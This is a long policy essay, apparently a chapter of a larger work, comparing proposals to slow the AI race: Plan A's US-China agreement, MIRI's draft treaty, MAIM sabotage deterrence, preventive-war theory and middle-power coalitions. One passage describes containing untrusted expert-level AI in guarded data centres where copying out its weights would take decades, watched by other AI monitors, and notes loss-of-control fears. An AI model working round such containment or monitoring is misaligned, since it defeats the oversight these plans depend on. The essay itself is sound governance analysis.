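The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year account of what the group thinks should happen. In this scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the scenario was written under the rule that the American government makes only good decisions, while all other countries behave realistically and try to thwart the United States whenever they would benefit.

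The agreement would start with controls on advanced AI chips. The companies that design and make them are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of the two. Both governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both would check where the chips went. Alexander calls this part easy. Smugglers have got around American export controls for years, but they were supplying Chinese buyers, and under Plan A the Chinese government would help to stop them.

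The two governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and investigators could trace most of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of the chips, but nobody has tested that figure against a government determined to hide them.

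The owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, which auditors from the other country could inspect. Equipment in each centre would show both governments what the chips were doing. This equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander expects engineers could have it ready in one to two years. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

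Outsiders need to understand a company's research as well as see what its chips are doing. Plan A would therefore make companies publish how they design and train their models and what they do to align them, though not their customers' conversations. Safety researchers everywhere could learn from each other's work, and outsiders could check which values a company was giving its AI. Companies and countries that were behind could also catch up. Kokotajlo wants this because he thinks it is dangerous for a few chief executives or one president to control the best AI.

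Existing companies would keep training better models, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use huge numbers of these systems for alignment research. Because the AI might not be fully trustworthy at that point, the plan relies on keeping it in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and on having AI from other companies and countries monitor it. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan pauses before building one. The pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

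The agreed pace is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In the story, the American economy nearly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Growth that fast could let one country outgrow its rivals, so the countries cap growth at one doubling a year and keep AI-driven industry in special zones that all of them can monitor. Other countries would have little say in the rules but would follow them in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the new wealth.

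Continued growth in compute makes a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. Kokotajlo thinks the world might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute by the time an agreement failed, so the race would restart much faster than before. He therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. A country could give its rival control of a kill switch, or build its new data centres where the rival could destroy them without attacking its territory. For example, American companies might build in Mongolia and Chinese companies in Canada. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction. Unlike sabotage without a treaty, it would require both sides to agree in advance to be vulnerable.

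The authors put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Why the deal could not last for ever

Alexander gives several reasons why the agreement has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. One is that treaties fail. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but New START broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a pause on AI ends before anyone has used it to make AI safe, the race starts again.

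Another reason is the 1.5% of chips that are unaccounted for. The plan assumes the worst case, in which a government has hidden them and is using them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that this government would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The hidden chips could do about one sixty-seventh as much research and training as all of today's chips. If better algorithms tripled what each chip could accomplish every year, the hidden chips would match what all of today's chips can do now in less than four years. If the improvement were only 1.5-fold a year, this would take more than ten years. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that an agreement that controlled chips and ignored research might stop working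 within a decade.

Ordinary technological progress also makes an agreement harder to verify. AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city may one day need only the computers of a university department. Almost anyone could then hide a dangerous project, and inspectors could no longer assure either government that the other was keeping its word.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought an efficient algorithm would probably defeat Plan A. If researchers can still talk freely, the commenter argued, somebody may publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to treat AI research like nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing findings. Plan A would do almost the opposite by requiring companies to publish their work.

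One reply was that Plan A already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Another reader estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on a lot of compute, which would make a breakthrough with little compute unlikely. A third pointed out that secrecy would not save the agreement either, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew of such an algorithm, each could run it where the other would never find it. One of the plan's authors added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if they had political support and somebody could reduce the harm.

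The reply about secrecy is convincing, but it doesn't help Plan A. If algorithms improve enough, every agreement that depends on counting chips will fail, whether researchers publish or not. Publication could make this happen sooner, since a hidden project would get each new idea without having to discover it. Plan A relies on open research making AI safe before it makes hidden projects dangerous.

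### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather stop AI development than slow it down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the kind of halt that Barnett and Scher recommend. The treaty would let people keep using today's AI.

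The treaty would limit the number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much training as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting them too high could be disastrous. The parties could change the limits later.

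Low limits also make cheating easier. A thousand chips, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days if each performed 400 trillion operations a second. Inspectors would therefore have to look for much smaller sites than under Plan A, where the data centres are the size of cities and fairly easy to find. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police combine supply records, electricity use, surprise inspections and reports from whistleblowers. A cheat would still need far more than one such run to build superintelligence.

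The limits would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would produce a model that would take 243 times as much compute today. The treaty would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check this partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the draft, because an idea is much harder to detect than a data centre.

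The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that ran the agreement, and other powerful countries could join later. The rest of the world has to take part too. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. The council's members would start by offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure. They would restrict exports of chips, and of what is needed to make them, to countries that refused to take part, and could add the usual forms of pressure, such as economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the members would disrupt the project.

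| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reach superintelligence safely, around 2040 | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
| Main limit | A ceiling on capability that rises | Caps on the size of training runs |
| Research | Companies publish it | The treaty bans the dangerous kinds |
| Response to a breach | Each side can destroy the other's new compute | Export controls, sanctions, then disruption |

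Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it. One of Plan A's authors told readers that a long shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. Which is better depends on how long alignment will take and how long a treaty can survive, and nobody knows either. If researchers need thirty years, Plan A's timetable is too short. But a halt that collapsed after ten years would gain little more than ten years of extra safety research.

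A participant in the same discussion suggested a compromise that would severely restrict the supply of chips but still let algorithms improve, though the shortage would slow their progress. The participant thought this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. It would avoid most of the difficulty of policing ideas, and it would be less dangerous if the agreement broke down, because the world would have built up less compute by then.

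### Disputes and false alarms

Both governments would have to decide what counts as dangerous, and they might disagree. An essay on an online forum, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that Plan A has no procedure for this. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that can learn while it works. This alarms American regulators, because they test models before release and such a model could change afterwards, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten each other before both countries ban the technique.

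The critic replies that this is what countries do when they have no agreement. Treaties are useful because they replace threats with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. The critic also doubts that the omission is accidental, because any rule that suited the United States would probably displease China. If only two countries vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

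One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author also argued that even a loose arrangement, with open research and rivals able to destroy each other's compute, would be a big improvement on the present. The critic responded that the looseness would stop governments from signing, because they would have to give their greatest rival the power to wreck their economy to avoid a vague and uncertain danger.

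A government might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both sides' compute in a dispute over something else. The Chinese government might worry that an unstable American president would do the same on impulse.

The critic's comparison with nuclear deterrence raises the more serious problem. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one, but an intelligence explosion has no such signal. A panel of experts, who often disagree, would have to assess the evidence, so a government might wait too long before destroying its rival's data centres, or destroy them by mistake.

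MIRI's draft handles alarms better, because instruments could establish whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas someone has to judge whether a new technique is unsafe. But the draft's ban on research would still require such judgements, and its council would also begin with two members. A workable agreement would probably need some hard limits that neither side could dispute, and a series of smaller penalties to use before anyone destroyed a data centre.

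### Surveillance

Verification could also let governments see almost everything people do with AI. The same critic points out that Plan A would put taps on the optical cables in data centres, giving governments physical access to people's exchanges with AI as readable text. If most work and much of private life came to depend on AI, a government with this access could watch nearly everyone. The plan would also ban new advanced models that can be downloaded, so people could not avoid the monitored data centres by running such a model at home.

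Under the plan, some data centres would protect privacy by deleting their customers' conversations, but only a limited amount of compute could work this way. The plan would allow the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, worldwide for AI that keeps no record, another 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version of the same protection, and 100 billion with none. Only about one chip in a thousand would offer any such privacy, and only one in a million the full version. The critic adds that nothing would make a government respect even these limits, while the plan has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving the agreement.

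In reply, the Plan A author said that surveillance would be worse in most of the other likely futures, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained and used it. The author also conceded that the plan would still work fairly well with far more private use and without the ban on downloadable models.

That concession weakens the case for the original limits, since a government that accepted them would be giving up privacy for a modest gain in safety. It also leaves unanswered another participant's objection that governments could adopt the controls and leave out the privacy protections. The author accepted that they might, but said the same was true of every other plan. A treaty could at least help by specifying what the monitoring equipment can record. If a device detected only whether chips were training a new model or running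 an old one, a rival could learn much of what it needs to know without the government learning much about its own citizens.

### Whether both sides would want it

Alexander thinks Beijing has good reasons to accept Plan A. It has similar worries about disruption and loss of control, and since it is losing the race, it would gain from an enforced tie. The critic doubts that Beijing sees itself as losing. China leads the United States in electric cars, batteries, rare earths, electricity generation and industrial robots, among other things. A rising power might not think that trailing by some months in AI justified one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

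The Plan A author agreed that this would undermine the argument about China, but pointed out that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. In general, the side that is falling behind has more to gain from a deal, so agreement is most likely when both sides fear they are falling behind, or when both are unsure.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it "permanently in second place". They think the United States must therefore be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. The trade in advanced chips is an obvious target, since China still cannot make enough of its own.

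A threat of this kind makes the alternative to a deal worse, but it may not be enough if the terms of the deal are poor. In the earlier example, where winning is worth 100 to Beijing and a deal is worth 40, Beijing should accept once its chance of winning falls below 40%. The threat is therefore enough if throttling would cut that chance from 45% to 25%. But if the deal would leave China second for good, Beijing might value it at only 10, or 8 after allowing for the same 20% risk of broken promises. Throttling would then have to cut its chance of winning to less than 8%.

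A threat also works only if Washington would carry it out when Beijing refused and drop it when Beijing agreed. The United States has tightened its chip controls several times without offering to lift them in return for restraint, so Beijing may expect to face them whatever it does. China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths that American industry needs.

In her Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) recommends the opposite approach of keeping talks on AI safety separate from the economic contest, so that nobody can use existential risks as bargaining chips. She reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, a suspicion that threats would confirm.

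Thorbecke's advice suits her modest aim, which is for each side to learn what the other fears and how it is dealing with the danger. The advice would be hard to follow in negotiations over a slowdown, because the chips that an agreement would count and control are also at the centre of the economic contest.

Terms that would satisfy China could lose American support. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, and MIRI's draft would freeze development before the United States could turn its lead into a greater advantage. To accept either, an American government would have to decide that safety mattered more than being first.

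Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The government might, for example, require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. If he is right, going first would set the United States back by less than the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated. But this would work only for a while, since Chinese companies might keep going on their own once they reached the frontier.

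### What the two governments have agreed

In 2026, the United States and China said they would resume official talks on AI safety, which had been suspended for two years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that he called the meeting successful. China's commerce ministry later said these trade talks had included the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

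Trump and Xi made the dialogue official at the White House a few days later. They agreed that it would cover the risks and benefits of AI and that the next exchange would take place by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November the two governments had still not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

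According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. The same source reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the talks but said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

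Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but not the military pledge. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

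Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The only meeting either government has clearly described is therefore the one in September, held as part of trade talks. The military pledge is welcome, but it concerns how armies use AI and would not slow down anyone building it.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, including on the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve their disagreements over AI chips and export controls. Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If Chinese companies are already learning to do without American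 chips, the threat of withholding them will weaken the longer Washington waits to use it in a negotiation.

In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist describes a visit to Beijing earlier that year that showed how far apart the two sides are. The columnist told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up their nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

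## Stopping a rival by sabotage, attack or the threat of either

A government that cannot get its rival to sign an agreement can still try to stop the rival's AI project by force or the threat of it. This needs nobody's consent, but between nuclear powers it could start a war worse than losing the race.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for AI dominance. Because every state would expect this, none would make such a bid.

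### How MAIM would work

Most writers on MAIM assume that the United States is ahead and China is behind. China would have a strong reason to stop an American superintelligence project early, whether it feared American domination or a loss of control over the AI. The United States would then have to choose between slowing down and risking a war, and MAIM rests on the assumption that it would slow down.

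In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can already carry out such threats. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too big and too hot to build underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block their supply of chips for months or years. A company that tried to protect itself against all of these threats would fall behind its competitors.

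A state would start with espionage, then secretly sabotage training runs, launch open cyberattacks, strike data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Oscar Delaney's review of the debate for IAPS adds more extreme steps, such as assassinating leading researchers or exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across the continent.

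Under MAIM, a state attacks a rival's AI project before it is finished. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but that depends on each side being able to destroy the other even after being hit first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

A threat of sabotage deters a government only if it makes racing a bad bet. Suppose a monopoly on superintelligence would be worth G more to a government than holding back, and a successful attack would leave it L worse off than holding back. If *q* is the probability that a rival attacks and succeeds, racing pays as long as (1 − *q*)G is greater than *q*L. The threat therefore works only if *q* is at least G/(G + L). With G = 100, this gives:

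| What a successful attack costs | L | Lowest *q* that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the project | 0 | 100% |
| The project, wasted money and a crisis | 20 | 83% |
| Damage as great as the prize | 100 | 50% |
| A ruinous war | 400 | 20% |

The first row matches an objection by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three strategists who wrote about MAIM for RAND. They argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on. A threat to sabotage just the project would then deter the state only if the sabotage were almost certain to succeed. A threat of wider punishment can deter at much lower odds, but is far more dangerous to carry out. A government that feared losing control of its own superintelligence would give G a lower value and be easier to deter.

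### Whether anyone could see the red line

Deterrence needs a red line, an act that the other side can see and that triggers the threatened response. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence and considers the red line its main weakness.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which a rival could react. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Such steps have already begun, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, and it would be hard to say when such help had become full automation.

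Drawing the line earlier, at training AI that could do such research, would be hard for other reasons. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so the line would also cover ordinary products. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from its spies' reports. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and worries that a sudden jump in capability could surprise a rival.

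Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. IAPS gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never did.

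In both examples, the deterred state can stay safe by refraining from a hostile act. But AI companies constantly improve their models for ordinary commercial reasons, and a government trying not to cross a vague line would not know which projects to stop.

An attack must also come early enough to stop the rival. Suppose China needs two months to notice that an American company has automated its research, two more to decide what to do and one to act. Those five months are short enough if the intelligence explosion takes a year, but too long if it takes three months. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the explosion taking months to years, but Abecassis notes that others find a much faster one plausible.

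Inspections would make it easier to tell when a rival had crossed a red line, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these activities more easily, but restricting them would also hold back useful AI.

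For now, weak security at AI companies lets foreign spies see a good deal. Better security would keep out thieves, but it would also make rivals more suspicious. IAPS therefore says that a supporter of MAIM might favour stopping short of the highest security level, among other policies.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. A developer that discovers a spoiled training run can go back to the last good copy of its model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread among many operators, who can switch off the power once they notice an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a state could rebuild its data centres, bury them, or spread its training over many sites. According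 to Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Defenders of MAIM answer that burying or scattering data centres is slow and expensive, so it would delay the frontrunner even without an attack. Sabotage can also do harm without destroying anything. IAPS points out that if China hid malicious code in an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might be afraid to use the model for military work.

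The country that is behind may only need to delay the leader. The American lead is about three months, so an attack that delayed American companies by six months would put China ahead, provided China lost no time itself. But the United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China. Two states that kept setting each other back might both move more slowly without either giving up.

### Whether a nuclear power would dare

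Wildeford and Delaney argue that the frontrunner could deter sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American threats of this kind as evidence that vague red lines work, but the same threats give China a reason not to attack an American data centre. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could encourage this preference by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

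Governments also regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the description of MAIM by Rehman and colleagues as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and its rivals are defending themselves. This may be a fair moral argument, but the state under attack might not agree, and whether there is a war depends on how it reacts.

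States might also attack by mistake. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia and may attack because it misreads the other's actions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that an agreed ladder of responses and regular talks would reduce it. Their reply is good if states would attack anyway, but if states would otherwise hold back, a doctrine of preparing attacks would make war more likely.

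In IAPS's review, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The steps also affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it doubts that the United States would back down.

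### What a state gains by holding back

A threat deters only if the threatened country believes complying will spare it. If China sabotaged American projects whatever the United States did, or kept building its own AI while the Americans paused, the United States would gain nothing by stopping. IAPS expects that a China worried enough to attack would also accept limits on its own AI. That is likely if Beijing mainly fears losing control of AI, but less likely if it mainly fears coming second.

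Russia poses a harder problem because it cannot compete at the frontier. It could sabotage both leading countries without losing anything, and it could not offer to slow its own development in return. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in this position might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

The frontrunner would have to give assurances too. One idea in IAPS's review is for the United States to instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. Beijing would have to trust that the rule existed and that the AI would obey it. The United States might also be unwilling to accept such a firm constraint.

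Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way towards agreements that states can check. They argue that governments will not rush to build systems for inspecting each other without a strong reason, and that no wary government would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. MAIM might therefore work better as a way to enforce a treaty than as a substitute for one. Plan A would use threats this way, letting each side destroy the other's new compute if the deal failed.

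### When a state would attack first

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, explains the temptation to do this with a theory that James Fearon published in 1995. War is wasteful, so two rational states should prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. Fearon gave two main reasons why they may fight anyway: they may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and they may be unable to make a believable promise to keep a deal. Delaney thinks the second reason matters more for superintelligence.

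Suppose two states are in a dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either, and an equal split is better for both. But if one of them is about to build superintelligence, its chance of winning may soon be 95%. It could then expect 95 − 10 = 85 from fighting, and would have no reason to leave its rival more than 15. The rival does better by attacking now, while fighting is still worth 40 to it. The frontrunner might sincerely promise it half, but nothing would make the frontrunner keep that promise later.

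Nuclear weapons change this result by making war more damaging. If each side would lose 60 in a war instead of 10, attacking now is worth −10 to the rival, so it does better by waiting. IAPS notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. If nuclear arsenals could also survive a rival's superintelligence, as Wildeford and Delaney think likely, a nuclear-armed laggard would lose less by coming second and have less reason to attack.

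In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI leads to a preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same two findings.

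In their framework, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, leaders would consider four variables: how the balance of power was about to change, how well an attack or another measure would prevent the change, what its downsides would be, and whether they thought conflict with the rival was coming anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to come quickly and to last.

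The second finding is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on the laggard's willingness to attack. A possible explanation is that a state with AGI knows what it would lose if others caught up, and may have better weapons to stop them. A laggard, by contrast, would have to attack a stronger enemy on the basis of a forecast. If so, the danger of war might increase after one side had won the race.

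Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma in this research for people who advise governments. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which often warns officials about powerful AI. Advisers would normally want governments to understand what is coming, but leaders who believe in AI's power are more likely to consider attacking a rival. MAIM also depends on leaders believing in AI's power, since a threat of sabotage is credible only if both governments think superintelligence could be decisive.

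### Making AI projects harder to attack

Mazarr proposes the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would make its own harder to attack by hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating them. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep up with it, and prepare society for AI-powered attacks and accidents. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on each side being able to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

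His plan assumes that superintelligence will come gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side complete superiority. He also thinks that neither government currently expects a sudden defeat. The small and fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models so far supports him, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen once AI did nearly all the research.

If AI progress became sudden, well-protected data centres could frighten a rival more than exposed ones. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that hardened its AI projects and refused to talk would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions. Mazarr's approach is therefore safer if progress stays gradual, while MAIM makes more sense if a small lead could quickly become decisive.

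In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against an adversary's new weapons. They say their strategy would neither win the race nor slow it down. It might prevent a war during the race, but companies and states would still be in a hurry and have reason to skimp on safety.

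### What simulation games can show

No state has yet attacked a rival's data centres to stop superintelligence, so researchers have used role-play instead. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and decide what to research, whom to work with and how to respond to crises. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They found that racing was destabilising, that good outcomes depended heavily on international cooperation, and that players often reached agreements that proved fragile. Cybersecurity also mattered greatly, because a lead was of little use if others could steal it.

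Abecassis describes similar experience with two other exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both went on developing AI at a slower pace. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development in any game, though he acknowledges that his sample is limited.

Such games are useful for finding moves that analysts have overlooked, but they are poor evidence of how likely those moves are. The designers decide how fast AI improves and how well sabotage works. If the rules let a developer recover from every cyberattack, no number of games will show that cyberattacks can stop it. The players also risk nothing, so someone playing Xi Jinping may order a strike that the real Xi would never consider. Even if blocs formed in most games and the losing side usually turned to force, those frequencies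 would not be estimates of the real-world odds.

### What states without frontier AI could do together

Most countries are not in the race but would suffer if it ended badly. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even the frontrunner's allies would have reason to fear an intelligence explosion, since a loss of control would threaten them too. Few of these middle powers could credibly threaten an American or Chinese data centre alone, so some proposals call for them to form a coalition and use economic pressure instead.

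Under these proposals, any country could join a coalition by agreeing not to build dangerous AI and to help enforce the rules. Members would publish thresholds in advance, such as a maximum size for training runs or a ban on fully automated AI research, and the penalty for crossing each one. A country that crossed the first threshold might lose access to some equipment, and one that went further might face a general trade embargo. The United States and China could join on the same terms as anyone else, and any sanctions on them would then end. O'Keefe's chip coalition and MIRI's draft treaty would have the leading powers put pressure on everyone else, whereas these proposals would have other countries put pressure on the leading powers.

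Such a coalition has one advantage over MAIM: because membership is open, the frontrunner knows what it will get for stopping. Announced thresholds also make mistakes less likely, but only if inspectors can measure whether they have been crossed. A limit on compute would be easier to enforce than a ban on automated research, which is hard to detect for the same reasons that a breach of MAIM's red line is. A mistaken sanction would also do less harm than a mistaken missile strike, and the coalition could reverse it.

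The coalition's greatest leverage would be over chips, because a Dutch embargo on ASML's machines could stop almost anyone from building new factories for the most advanced chips. Existing factories would keep working, however, and most are in Taiwan, which depends on American protection and would be very unlikely to join an embargo against the United States. If the coalition did stop all new chips, a country that had planned to quadruple its compute every year would have a quarter of the planned amount after one year and a sixteenth after two. But better algorithms would still get more out of the chips it already had.

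An embargo on chips would also affect the two leaders unequally. China already lacks ASML's best machines, so the embargo would mainly affect the United States, and Washington would probably see it as favouring China. General trade sanctions would be more even-handed. Countries other than the United States and China produce more than half of the world's output, so both would suffer if most of those countries stopped trading with them, though the sanctioning countries would suffer too.

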